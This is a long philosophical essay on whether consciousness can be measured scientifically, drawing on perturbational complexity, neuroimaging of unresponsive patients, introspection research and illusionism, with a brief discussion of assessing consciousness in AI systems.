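Some philosophers doubt that anyone could develop a consciousness meter in the same way. To calibrate it, researchers would already have to know who is conscious. They find this out by asking people, who answer by introspection, which is one of the things the researchers want to check. Elizabeth Irvine argues that without a second method, nobody can tell when a report is mistaken.

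Matthias Michel, in *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, replies that researchers have a second method, and that it can help even though it is inaccurate. In a typical experiment, a shape flashes on a screen. The participant says whether it was a square or a diamond, and then whether she saw it or guessed. The first answer shows how well she can tell the shapes apart. The better people see something, the more likely they are to be conscious of it, so her score is some evidence of what she experienced. Her second answer is also evidence, because people can usually tell whether they are conscious of something.

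People's reports of what they see agree with their scores on identifying it in easy cases, such as when a large picture of a squirrel stays on the screen for three seconds. The two conflict in blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can often identify things they insist they don't see. Michel thinks there is good reason to believe these patients. If they are right, a procedure that relied on reports and matched the scores in ordinary cases would be more accurate than the scores alone, just as the thermometer was more accurate than judging temperature by hand.

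Andy McKilliam, in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, agrees that calibration is possible but thinks this comparison makes it look too easy. The lukewarm water in the bucket feels different to each hand, so people can tell that something is wrong before they use a thermometer. Patients with blindsight have no such clue, because they don't contradict themselves. Also, unlike two people who disagree about the temperature of a pool, two people who describe their experiences differently may both be right.

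McKilliam proposes looking for the best explanation of all the evidence together. For example, most people say they have something like a faint visual experience when they picture their house, but some say they have none. In the first group, imagining something bright affects the size of the pupils much as seeing it does, and reading frightening stories makes the skin sweat more. In the second group, researchers found no pupil response and a weaker skin response. A good explanation is that one kind of brain process produces the images, the reports and the bodily effects. If someone claimed to have vivid images but showed none of the effects, and nobody could find a fault in the tests, it would be reasonable to suspect that he was wrong about his own experience.

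That seems right, but the method works only if most reports are roughly accurate. It could show that one person was mistaken about having mental images, but hardly that everyone was.

### The echo of a magnetic pulse

The perturbational complexity index is probably the closest thing to a consciousness meter so far. Casali (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, explains how to calculate it:

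1. A coil held against the head gives the brain a short magnetic pulse.
2. Sixty electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical response over the next 300 milliseconds.
3. A computer estimates where in the cortex the activity took place. It then fills in a table with a row for each place and a column for each moment, writing 1 where the pulse had a significant effect and 0 everywhere else.
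4. The computer measures how hard the table is to compress, and adjusts the result for the proportion of 1s.

To measure compressibility, the computer breaks the data into pieces, ending each piece as soon as it contains a sequence that has not come up before. The string 0101010101010101 has three pieces: 0, 1, and a remainder that repeats what came earlier. The string 0001101001000101 is just as long but has six pieces: 0, 001, 10, 100, 1000 and 101.

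A brain's response is easy to compress if the pulse affects only a small area, because nearly all the entries are then 0. It is also easy to compress if the whole cortex does the same thing at once. One volunteer scored 0.51 when awake and 0.21 in deep sleep. A stronger pulse during sleep set off activity across much of the brain, but the score rose only to 0.23 because the activity was uniform.

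| Condition | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 0.44 to 0.67 |
| Non-REM sleep, when people dream less | 0.18 to 0.28 |
| Unconscious under midazolam, propofol or xenon | 0.12 to 0.31 |
| Locked-in syndrome (aware, but able to move only the eyes) | 0.51 to 0.62 |
| Minimally conscious state (some purposeful behaviour) | 0.32 to 0.49 |
| Vegetative state (awake, but with only reflex movements) | 0.19 to 0.31 |

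In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) then calibrated the index on 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious. Some had been dreaming or under ketamine, which can leave people unresponsive while they have vivid experiences they later describe. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious conditions without error. The result is a little less impressive because the researchers chose the cut-off to fit these same people.

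They then used the cut-off on new patients, and it identified 36 of the 38 who were minimally conscious, or 94.7 per cent. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues, 2020) reports that the same cut-off identified 11 of 12 such patients in Moscow.

Of the 43 patients doctors had diagnosed as vegetative, 9 also scored above the cut-off. They may have been conscious but unable to show it, or the index may have given false alarms, and nobody could find out by asking them. In Moscow, 4 of 11 such patients had high scores. Six months later, the researchers had news of three of them, of whom one had become minimally conscious and two had not improved.

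Any errors in the reports behind the index therefore carry over to it. A volunteer who reports no experience under an anaesthetic may have had one and forgotten it. But the people who dreamed or took ketamine are a good test, because an observer at the bedside would have judged them unconscious. The index classified them as conscious, in agreement with their later reports, which is hard to explain if no instrument can register consciousness at all.

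### Imagining a game of tennis

Another method is to ask patients to imagine doing something. In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues tested a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months after a brain injury. They put her in a scanner and asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, a medical review, reports that each request produced a distinct pattern of brain activity, similar to the pattern in healthy volunteers. The volunteers served as the standard because they could confirm that they had imagined what the researchers asked.

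*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) reports on 353 patients at six centres whose brain activity was tested for responses to commands, using brain scans, electrodes or both. Of the 241 patients who did not visibly respond to commands, 60 (one in four) responded in their brain activity. About half of those 60 had already shown other signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. The rest had diagnoses of coma or a vegetative state.

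The brain tests also missed most of the 112 patients who could follow commands at the bedside, detecting only 43. Scans and electrodes agreed barely more often than chance, scoring between 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Bodien and colleagues suggest that the tasks are harder than they look, since patients have to remember the instruction and keep following it for minutes, and that patients' awareness comes and goes. A negative result is therefore very weak evidence that someone is unconscious.

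A positive result is much more informative than a negative one, because a damaged brain is unlikely to keep producing the right pattern at the right times by coincidence. A sceptic can suggest that the patient follows the instruction without experiencing anything, as one could of a patient who squeezes a doctor's hand when asked, but few people would doubt the second patient's consciousness for this reason.

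### Can a scan overrule someone in pain?

Doctors usually assess a patient's pain by asking the patient to rate it. Researchers have long looked for a biomarker, a biological measurement that could supplement or replace the rating, with mixed results. Turgut, Zebhauser and colleagues (2026) used recordings of the brain's electrical activity at rest to predict how much pain people said they were in, and tried 72 combinations of data and methods. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.15 with the ratings, which means they explained about 2 per cent of the variation.

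Models for individual patients have done better. Neuroscience News' *AI Decodes the "Brain Fingerprint" of Chronic Pain* describes researchers who, over six months, scanned the brains of people with fibromyalgia, which causes widespread pain. They could track changes in a patient's pain, but the brain pattern they used to do so was quite different from one patient to another.

Vollert, Pogatzki-Zahn and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why pain biomarkers cannot replace the patient experience* that the patient's own report will always be the gold standard. Choong-Wan Woo summarises their reasons in *Towards a holistic understanding of pain in the biomarker age*. They include that people differ, that different patterns of brain activity can have the same result, and that the same brain region can do several jobs. Woo accepts that no biomarker can prove or disprove someone's pain, but thinks biomarkers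 could still be useful. In a drug trial, for example, they might help show whether a painkiller works or patients only expect it to. They might also help patients whom doctors tend not to believe.

People once judged temperature by hand, but they wanted to know about the water, so they trusted the thermometer when the two differed. A doctor who treats pain, however, wants to know how the patient feels. If a scan shows nothing while an honest patient is in agony, the scan has missed the pain. Vollert and colleagues therefore seem right that biomarkers should not replace patients' reports. But patients can forget last week's pain, use a rating scale oddly or lie, and in such cases a biomarker could correct the rating, which is only a report of the feeling.

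### Taking away the button

If researchers always ask people what they experience, they may confuse the brain activity behind the experience with the activity behind the answer. No-report experiments are meant to avoid this. For example, if one eye is shown a grid drifting left and the other a grid drifting right, people usually see one grid for a few seconds, then the other. Their eyes tend to follow whichever grid they are seeing. Researchers first check that the eye movements match what people report, then stop asking and rely on the eye movements.

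When Stefan Frässle and colleagues did this in 2014, they found less activity in the front of the brain than when people had to report each change. Some of the activity in the earlier experiments was apparently due to reporting the changes rather than seeing them. But Ned Block points out that people who don't have to report a change may still notice it and think about it. The experiments also still depend on reports, because researchers would not know what the eye movements meant without them.

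A much larger experiment tested two theories of consciousness. According to global workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it to many specialised systems at once. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is integrated information, or Φ (phi), roughly how much a system does as a whole beyond what its parts do separately. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on what each theory predicted and what would count against it.

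*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the Cogitate consortium's results. The 256 participants looked at pictures while the researchers recorded their brain activity in one of three ways. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, neither theory's central prediction was fully confirmed. Workspace theorists had expected a burst of activity at the front of the brain when a picture disappeared, but there was none, although the same areas had responded strongly when it appeared. Integrated information theorists had expected areas at the back of the brain to stay synchronised while the picture was visible, but they did not.

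The consortium declined to call either theory false, and some workspace theorists have interpreted the data differently. Still, researchers made predictions about consciousness and got unwelcome results, which one might not expect if instruments could not be used to study it. The result does not discredit the complexity index. Its developers drew on ideas about integration, but they calibrated it against reports, and it does not measure Φ.

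### Love's argument

Love, who thinks that understanding requires a feeling, believes that all this work is valuable but cannot settle who is conscious. His argument, from June 2026, goes roughly like this:

1. Scientific findings do not depend on anyone's point of view. Any capable observer could in principle check them, including an alien.
2. Consciousness is first-personal by nature, because it consists in how things are for a subject.
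3. Nothing can take us from facts of the first kind to facts of the second.
4. So no scientific measurement could settle whether a person, an animal or a machine is conscious.

Love considers whether physics might help with premise 3. On the relational interpretation of quantum mechanics, a system has a physical state only in relation to another system. But physicists state the laws connecting these perspectives from no particular perspective, and no comparable law connects a brain with what its owner feels.

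Love also thinks that any theory equating consciousness with something measurable will lead to conclusions no one can check. His example is integrated information theory, which equates consciousness with integrated information, measured as Φ. A suitably connected power grid might have more Φ than a human brain, but no one could check whether it was conscious, because the grid can't report what its experience is like.

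As a quick test of claims about consciousness, he suggests replacing the word with "the meaning of life" and seeing whether the claim sounds absurd. Researchers can survey what people think the meaning of life is, but nobody expects them to measure it.

Love also applies the argument to AI. In May 2026 the biologist Richard Dawkins spent a couple of days talking to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and told it, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!" Love thinks Dawkins and the critics who ridiculed him both made the mistake of assuming that evidence could decide whether Claude is conscious.

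He is confident that a calculator is not conscious, so he does not treat all claims about consciousness as equally plausible. But he says that people reach such conclusions through analogy, behaviour, philosophical argument and accumulated wisdom, which are not scientific ways of measuring consciousness.

The test about the meaning of life proves little. Replacing "sleep" with "the meaning of life" would make a paper on sleep sound just as absurd, yet scientists can study sleep. Premise 1 is more important, and it is true of scientists' evidence, since anyone can check the recordings that Casarotto and colleagues made. But that doesn't mean the evidence can't be about something only one person feels, just as evidence that exists now can be about the past.

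Love also accepts that science can reveal when consciousness breaks down under anaesthesia, which requires some way of telling whether a given patient is still conscious. If the evidence is good enough for an anaesthetist, it is unclear why it should be dismissed when a patient can't speak. Love could answer that such evidence never amounts to proof, which is true, but scientists rarely have proof of anything they can't observe directly.

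### Evidence for what nobody can see

Physicists believe in many things that nobody has seen. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an undetected particle might account for energy that seemed to go missing in some kinds of radioactive decay. Physicists detected the particle, now called the neutrino, in 1956 by the traces of its rare collisions with other particles. One could similarly argue that consciousness is the best explanation of what people say about their experiences and of the accompanying brain activity.

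One weakness of the comparison is that Pauli needed the neutrino to explain the missing energy, while a physiologist might not need pain to explain a cry, as Schrödinger argued about the pinched man. Identity theorists can reply that the pain is some of the nerve impulses that explain the cry. Someone who thinks experiences have no effects can't give this reply. Johannes Kleiner and Stephan Hartmann have stated a version of the difficulty as a theorem.

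Even someone who thinks experiences have no effects can use instruments as evidence of them. If you see distant lightning, you can conclude that there was thunder, even if you didn't hear it, because lightning causes thunder. If brain activity causes experiences, an instrument that detects the activity likewise provides evidence of the experience. A volunteer can begin to learn the connection from her own case by comparing her scores with what she remembers. She then has to assume that other people are like her. That is a large step from one case, but other people have similar brains and say similar things about their experiences.

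So step 5 is too strong if "register" means "provide good evidence of". Defenders of the omission argument could instead claim only that no instrument displays what an experience is like. That is plausible, but a thermometer doesn't display what heat is like either, and people still accept that it registers heat.

### Mice, neurons in a dish and machines

We trust all these instruments because of evidence from people who can talk, and that evidence gives weaker support as researchers move away from people. In 2024 Tim Bayne and colleagues reviewed tests for consciousness and found that there are no tests for many of the groups that most need them. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes planned experiments on monkeys and mice that will test the same two theories as the Cogitate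 experiment. These animals have a cortex much like ours, but they cannot say what they experienced.

Researchers often look for abilities that go with consciousness in people. One is trace conditioning, which is learning to connect two events separated by a gap, such as a tone and a later puff of air to the eye. If people can do this only when they are conscious of the connection, perhaps animals that can do it are conscious too. As Eric Schwitzgebel notes in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, Michel has challenged this kind of inference. An ability might depend on consciousness in people but on something else in a snail.

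Many animals share more with us than a single ability. Fish, for example, have nerve endings that respond to injury, and they learn to avoid what injures them. Love points out that decades of research on fish have changed people's opinions without settling whether fish feel pain. The question may remain open only because the evidence is incomplete, since shared ancestry gives some reason to expect similar nervous systems to do similar things.

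Researchers can also calculate a measure of complexity when nobody knows what the result means. *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures* applies such measures, including the perturbational index, to neurons grown in a dish. Nobody could have found a cut-off for consciousness in these cultures, because none has ever reported an experience. In 2022 another group taught about 800,000 cultured neurons to play the video game Pong and wrote in the title of their paper that the neurons "exhibit sentience", but skill at Pong is poor evidence of sentience.

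Patrick Butlin and colleagues propose assessing AI systems with several theories of consciousness at once. They derive indicators from theories such as global workspace theory and the theory that the brain needs a model of its own attention, then check which indicators a system has. Love calls this a surrender, because it amounts to admitting that nobody knows which measure is right. That is a little unfair. Doctors who are unsure of a diagnosis also consider symptoms of several diseases, and a system with none of the indicators is a worse candidate for consciousness than one with most of them.

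But doctors can usually check later who had which disease. A language model's statements are little help here, because it learned to talk about experience from text that people wrote, and it might say much the same things whether or not it had any experience. Experiments on people alone can't show whether a global workspace would be enough for consciousness without a living brain, because every person who has a workspace also has a living brain. So Love's pessimism is much more convincing for machines than for the patient in the scanner.

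## How reliable first-person detection is

According to step 6 of the omission argument, each of us detects consciousness and reasoning in our own case. But detectors can be wrong. A metal detector may beep when there is no metal or fail to beep over a buried coin. Introspection might likewise lead people to believe they have experiences they don't have, or to miss some that they do.

It is also unclear what does the detecting. In 1830 the French philosopher Auguste Comte argued that people cannot observe their own thinking, because the thinker would have to split in two, with one half reasoning while the other watched. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes how early psychologists replied. William James recommended looking back on a thought immediately after having it. Wilhelm Wundt agreed that attention disturbs many mental processes, but thought that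 seeing red is much the same whether or not one attends to it. More recently, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has denied that there is a single faculty of introspection. He thinks people judge their own experiences using whatever abilities help, as they do when taking in a poster at a conference.

### What I might be unable to get wrong

Philosophers since Descartes have often held that people know their own minds with special certainty. This idea combines several claims:

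- I cannot be wrong that I am conscious.
- I cannot be wrong about what my experience is like.
- Only I can know what my experience is like.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. Someone who says "I am speaking" out loud cannot be wrong, but everyone else in the room knows it too. The only witness to a car accident may be wrong about the colour of the car. Step 6 doesn't depend on any of the three claims, since a detector can be useful without being perfect. But step 7, that consciousness and reasoning are detectable only from the first-person standpoint, depends on something close to the claim that only I can know.

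### Thoughts without images

The first experimental psychologists thought introspection was hard. Wundt reportedly ignored reports from anyone who had practised fewer than 50,000 times, and the American psychologist Edward Titchener wrote a 1,600-page training manual. Titchener believed that thinking consists entirely of sensations and images, including words people hear in their heads, but a group of psychologists at Würzburg in Germany disagreed.

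The psychologist Karl Bühler gave experienced observers questions they could not answer without thinking, such as whether they could calculate the speed of a falling body. The observers answered yes or no and then described what they had experienced. One observer had to judge a saying about justice leading to chaos. He suddenly thought of Herbert Spencer's criticism of altruism, but reported no image at that point except the word "Spencer". Bühler concluded that people can have thoughts without images. Titchener replied that the observers had described what they were thinking about rather than what thinking was like. He compared them to beginners who try to judge how loud two noises are, but end up judging how far the balls that made the noises fell.

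Neither side persuaded the other, and behaviourists cited such disputes as a reason to abandon introspection. If the two groups really disagreed about what thinking is like, some highly trained observers were wrong about their own experience, unless people in Würzburg thought differently from people in America. But *Imageless Thought* (2006) describes another possibility. The psychologists Christy Monson and Russell Hurlburt argued in 1993 that observers on both sides had reported imageless thoughts, but Titchener's side had described them differently, for example as images "too faint to describe". In that case the observers' reports largely agreed, and the psychologists disagreed about how to interpret them.

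Philosophers still disagree about whether thinking has an experience of its own, beyond images and feelings. Participants in a 2002 summer seminar in Santa Cruz spent a week on the question, and at the end 17 said it does and 8 said it doesn't. Schwitzgebel (2007) points out in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* that they had been thinking all week, so they should have been able to agree about their thoughts as easily as about the seminar table. If the eight were right, that supports Peter Carruthers's view that people have no direct access to their own reasoning.

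### Stockings, faces and jam

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people often do not know why they do things. In one study, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings in a row. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. When the researchers suggested that position might have influenced them, nearly all denied it. In another study, participants who heard that a job applicant had spilled coffee rated the applicant's flexibility differently than those who had not, without realising that the coffee had affected their judgement.

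Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, describes another of their examples. Researchers gave people with insomnia a dummy pill and told them it would cause a rapid heartbeat and other symptoms of sleeplessness. The participants reported falling asleep faster on those nights, presumably because they blamed the pill for their restlessness. But none of them thought the pill had affected their sleep, and they gave other plausible explanations.

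Nisbett and Wilson found that participants explained their own behaviour much as outsiders did. They concluded that people explain their own behaviour by applying the same everyday theories they apply to anyone else, not by looking inward.

A shopper who is wrong about why she preferred a pair of stockings can still be right about how they felt in her hand. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people can know their current sensations with "near certainty", so their results do not count against the claim that I cannot be wrong about what my experience is like. They do count against the idea that only I can know my reasons, because the researchers knew something about the shoppers' choices that the shoppers didn't. That is a problem for step 7 in the case of rationality, since the juror who dislikes the defendant's face may sincerely believe that the evidence persuaded her.

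In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) went further and got people to explain choices they had never made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand each participant the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed immediately in only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13 per cent. Including trials where they said afterwards that they had noticed, the figure was still no more than 26 per cent. Participants were no more likely to notice the swap when the two faces looked very different.

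Independent raters found these explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some participants who had chosen a blonde woman said they had liked her dark hair. Others gave their original reason, such as a woman's smile, while holding a picture of someone solemn. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that some participants had noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it.

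Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick with jam and tea. Shoppers tasted or smelled two varieties and chose one. The researchers secretly switched the contents, then had the shoppers sample their supposed choice again while explaining why they chose it. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

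The jam experiment bears more directly on experience, because the two jams taste so different. But a shopper who praises the grapefruit may be correctly describing what she is tasting now, even though she wrongly thinks it is the jam she chose a minute ago. The experiment shows that people can easily lose track of an experience once it is over. This is a problem for James's advice to look back on thoughts, though he meant people to do so immediately.

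### The edge of the visual field

Schwitzgebel thinks people also make large mistakes about their current experience. When he asks people how much of a desk they see clearly at once, most say a fairly wide area. He suggests a test, taken from Dennett, in which a person draws a playing card without looking at it, stares at a point straight ahead, and slowly brings the card in from the side at arm's length. Most people are surprised by how near the centre of their vision the card has to be before they can tell a jack from a queen. The eye picks up fine detail only within a degree or two of the centre, an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length.

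The card shows only what people can make out. Their experience might still be clear all over if the brain fills in the rest from memory. So Schwitzgebel asks people to attend to parts of the scene they are not looking at. Most of them eventually say that things look indistinct even a few degrees from the centre, and that they were wrong before. He suspects they went wrong because they looked straight at each thing on the desk when they wondered whether it looked clear. Their earlier and later reports contradict each other, so introspection has misled them at least once.

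Someone could reply that both answers were correct, because introspecting changed the experience. Schwitzgebel answers that people would then be wrong to think they had made a mistake. He also thinks such a large change in how clearly people see should show up in eyesight tests.

This is good evidence against the claim that people cannot be wrong about what their own experience is like. It is weaker evidence that introspection is hopeless, because people seem to have corrected their mistake by introspecting more carefully. Schwitzgebel also accepts that it is hard to be wrong about a vivid pain or a bright red object straight ahead, but he thinks people are about as unlikely to be wrong about the chair they are sitting on.

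He uses himself as an example of how other people can sometimes detect a person's feelings better than that person can. His wife tells him he seems angry about having to wash the dishes again. He sincerely looks for the anger and can't find any, but he says he is usually wrong, because she reads his face better than he introspects. If he did feel angry, his wife knew something about his experience that he didn't, though one could object that he was angry without feeling it.

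Giustina and Kriegel (2017), in *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, reply to such arguments by distinguishing awareness of an experience from awareness *that* it is of a certain kind. Similarly, a walker can see a starling without seeing that it is a starling, and if she calls it a blackbird, she has still seen it. This may be enough for step 6, since people could detect their experiences while describing them badly, but researchers have to rely on the descriptions.

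### A beep at random

Hurlburt thinks people can describe their experiences much better with the right help. In his method, called descriptive experience sampling, a person carries a beeper that goes off at random during the day. At each beep she notes what she was experiencing just before it. The next day an investigator interviews her about these moments and tries to correct any mistakes. Some people take half an hour to describe a single second.

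Hurlburt does not ask people why they had an experience or whether it was typical. Nisbett and Wilson had accepted that people might report their mental processes accurately if researchers interrupted them at the right moment, told them to pay attention and coached them. Hurlburt points out that he does all three. Like Bühler, he found that people report thoughts without words or images. In *Unsymbolized thinking*, Hurlburt and Akhter (2008) consider such thoughts a distinct form of experience.

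Piccinini (2010) discusses the case of a woman called Fran in *Scientific Methods Must Be Public, and Descriptive Experience Sampling Qualifies*. Her reports suggested that she could have as many as ten mental images at once, that these could last for days, and that nothing in them stood out against a background. Hurlburt therefore predicted that she would not see the usual switch between a vase and two faces in an ambiguous drawing, and she said she didn't. She also used to watch three televisions at once, and could count money while taking part in one conversation and listening to another. When her psychiatric symptoms improved, her experiences became simpler and she began to see figures against backgrounds.

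The drawing is not a fully independent test, because Hurlburt had to rely on what Fran said she saw. The televisions are better evidence, though they don't show that she had ten images. The case suggests that careful interviews can reveal things about a person's experience that neither the person nor the interviewer would have guessed. It also counts against the claim that only Fran can know about her experience, since Hurlburt learned about it by asking her.

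Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel (2011) explain in *Presuppositions and Background Assumptions* that the philosopher Christopher Hill doubts any method can avoid Titchener's problem. People need concepts to describe their experiences, and these concepts already involve theories. Hill would rather give people better concepts than ask them to set theirs aside. This might help, but the people who learned Titchener's concepts could also have said that they had been given better ones.

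### Does evidence have to be public?

Even if people's reports were usually accurate, they might not count as scientific evidence. Scientists normally expect others to be able to check their observations, and nobody else can introspect Fran's images. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in 1997 that scientists should drop this expectation. He thought consciousness researchers already rely on private evidence. In a passage quoted in *First-person Data vs. Sense Data*, he says that the subject's introspection "discloses a private, subjective event", and that scientists treat this event itself as evidence. He also rejected the weaker requirement that somebody be able to show publicly that a method is reliable.

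Piccinini thinks that allowing private evidence would let in a lot of nonsense. For example, some people claim you can see a coloured aura around someone by staring at the middle of their forehead for thirty seconds. Most people who try it don't see one, but if evidence can be private, believers can say that only gifted people see auras. Piccinini therefore insists that a scientific method must be public, meaning that different investigators can use it on the same question and will get the same data.

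He thinks researchers can still use reports, because the subject is a kind of self-measuring instrument. In *The unreliability of introspection*, he adds that the scientist's method begins only after the subject has produced the report. Any number of scientists can then record Fran's words, classify them independently and compare them with her behaviour. If she contradicts herself, they can ask more questions or wait for more beeps. According to Piccinini, Goldman's view is that only a contradiction could show a report to be wrong.

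Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel say they don't much care which side is right, because they can't think of an experiment that one side would allow and the other forbid. Piccinini answers that researchers who regard the data as private are less likely to check them. That may be true of some researchers, but it concerns their habits, not whether the data are private. On that question, his comparison with instruments seems right, since a thermometer's reading is public even though only the thermometer is in the oven.

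Goldman could reply that Fran's images are still private. Piccinini agrees that nobody else has them and that she has more direct access to them. But he thinks other people can know about them at least as accurately as she does, because they can combine her reports with other evidence. A defender of step 7 therefore has to say that only the subject can detect her experience *directly*. This claim is much easier to believe, and it allows instruments to detect experience indirectly.

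Daniel Dennett proposed a method he called heterophenomenology, the study of someone else's experience. Researchers record what a person says about her experience and treat her as the authority on how things seem to her, but not on what is actually going on. Dennett compares them to anthropologists who write down everything a tribe believes about a forest god without deciding whether he exists. The researchers then use brain activity, behaviour and anything else they can observe to explain why she says what she does.

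This is a sensible way to collect data, and Dennett says that researchers on the mind have always worked this way. But he also claims that reports, together with what happens in people's brains and surroundings, are *all* the data a theory of consciousness has to explain. Chalmers disagrees because he counts the experience itself as data too. The method does not settle which of them is right, just as an anthropologist who stays neutral about the forest god cannot conclude from her notebooks alone that there is no god.

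### Whose observation is it?

Max Velmans thinks both sides exaggerate the difference between observing something and experiencing it. In *An Epistemology for the Study of Consciousness* (2007), he imagines a woman looking at a light while an experimenter watches the light and her brain. Like the two people in Realpe-Gómez's optical illusion example, they can exchange roles, in this case just by turning their heads. The light looks the same to each of them as before, so it would be odd if the experimenter's view of it had changed from an objective observation into a subjective experience.

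In *A Reflexive Science of Consciousness* (1993), Velmans concludes that every observation is somebody's private experience, and that observed events are public only in the sense of "private experience shared". Two astronomers who look at the moon have similar experiences, and so do two people who stare at a red circle and then look away and see an after-image. Anyone with normal eyesight can repeat either observation. Researchers can also test whether aspirin relieves pain, although each patient feels only their own pain. On this view, evidence is more or less public depending on how widely people can share the experience.

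This is a good reply to someone who thinks that after-images are too private for science. But the moon and a pain still differ, because the astronomers have separate experiences of one moon, while two patients with toothache have two toothaches. Velmans himself says that both people in his example have access to the light, but only the woman has access to her experience, which the experimenter has to infer. He shows that science can work with this kind of inference, but not that introspection is accurate, since people can all make the same mistake, as the question about the desk suggests.

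### Might consciousness itself be an illusion?

None of these experiments shows that anyone has been wrong to think they were conscious. Schwitzgebel accepts that such a mistake might be impossible, but he does not think this would be much evidence that introspection is reliable. "I'm thinking" is true whenever anyone thinks it, even if a stroke caused the thought, just as "This sentence has five words" is true whenever anyone says it. "I am conscious" is likewise automatically true only if nobody could think it without being conscious.

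The philosopher Keith Frankish denies that people are conscious in the sense they usually suppose. On this view, known as illusionism, someone with toothache really is in a state that makes her wince, complain and call the dentist. But introspection represents this state as having a felt quality, and Frankish thinks it has no such quality. Illusionists sometimes compare the state to a wooden object built by the psychologist Richard Gregory, which is real but looks from one angle like a solid triangle that could not possibly exist. If Frankish is right, people do not detect phenomenal consciousness, so step 6 is false. Physicists would not have left it out of their theories either, because it would not exist.

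The obvious reply is that an illusion is itself an experience. If it seems to me that I have toothache, then I am in pain, even if the dentist finds nothing wrong. John Searle made this objection to Dennett, whose view is similar, arguing that in the case of consciousness the appearance *is* the reality.

Schwitzgebel's paper, though not about Frankish, distinguishes two uses of "appears." "It appears that the Democrats are headed for defeat" only expresses an opinion, and the speaker need not be having any particular experience. But someone who looks at a visual illusion and says that the top line appears longer is describing how it looks, and may know that the lines are equal. Searle's reply works if seeming to be in pain is like the second case. Frankish says it is more like the first, because the brain represents the pain as having a felt quality, and this representing does not have to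 feel like anything. In a comment on *First-person Data vs. Sense Data*, one reader asks why we should not identify such qualities with the intuition that we have them.

This makes illusionism consistent, but it is very hard to believe during a toothache. The pain does not seem like an opinion, and people can change their opinions about it without reducing the pain. Even if a brain would produce this conviction whether or not it was true, illusionists need an argument that it is false, and the experiments on introspection do not provide one. People who misjudged how much of a desk they could see clearly were wrong about the details of an experience, but that is no reason to think they weren't having one, and Schwitzgebel himself assumes they were.

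According to Closer to Truth's *Schwitzgebel's Unreliable Introspection, Indeterminate Boundaries, Metaphysical Humility*, Schwitzgebel thinks people who deny that consciousness exists seem convincing only because they include too much in its definition. He would define consciousness by pointing to examples, such as a vivid pain, and leave open what they have in common and how well people can describe them. An illusionist might accept that these examples exist and say they are all brain states with certain functions. The dispute would then be about what pain is, and a person's certainty that she is in pain would not settle it.

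## How something only its subject can detect could affect what the subject says

People talk about their pains, and talking is a physical event. Suppose a researcher straps a metal plate to a volunteer's leg, asks her to press a button when it hurts, and slowly heats the plate. She feels pain, judges "I am in pain" and presses the button. Her finger moves because a muscle in her forearm contracts. The muscle contracts because it receives impulses from the spinal cord, which has received impulses from the motor cortex. The activity in the motor cortex followed activity elsewhere in the brain, which followed signals from the skin under the plate.

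The pain is not on this list, at least not under that name. Yet the volunteer would say she pressed the button because it hurt. If step 7 of the omission argument is right that only she can detect the pain, it is hard to see how the pain could have made her press the button.

### Looking for a gap in the chain

If causal closure is true, every event in the chain has a sufficient physical cause, and none needs a non-physical pain. One argument for closure comes from the conservation of energy. In *Consciousness Makes a Difference*, the physicist Avshalom Elitzur argues that if anything other than mechanical forces affected the motion of billiard balls, their energy and momentum would change without a physical source. He thinks the same must be true of a person who picks a rose because of how red it looks.

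On its own, the argument from conservation of energy is close to circular. Energy stays constant only in a system that nothing acts on from outside, and people who think minds act on brains will say that the brain is not such a system. The question therefore has to be settled by measurement. Around 1900, Wilbur Atwater and Francis Benedict shut volunteers in a sealed chamber for days at a time and found that the energy they gave off as heat and work matched the energy from their food to well within one per cent. But a person uses about ten million joules a day, so even an error of a tenth of one per cent would be ten thousand joules. A neuron needs less than a billionth of a joule to fire, so the experiment could not have detected a mind adding enough energy to trigger one.

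Physiologists have better evidence from neurons. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the nerve impulse in a squid by the movement of sodium and potassium ions through the wall of the nerve fibre. They calculated from their equations that the impulse should travel at 18.8 metres per second, and measured 21.2. Others have since explained many kinds of neuron in much the same way, without finding a step that required a further cause. Still, nobody has traced every step from the heat of a hot plate to the press of a button.

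Sean Carroll, who asked how the electrons in our atoms could fail to obey their equations, also makes a more general argument from particle physics. According to quantum field theory, any unknown particle or field that could push on the electrons in a neuron could also be produced by smashing electrons into their antiparticles. Physicists have run such collisions many times, and have also looked for unknown forces between ordinary objects. Carroll concludes that anything they could have missed must be too weak, too short-lived or too short in range to affect a brain.

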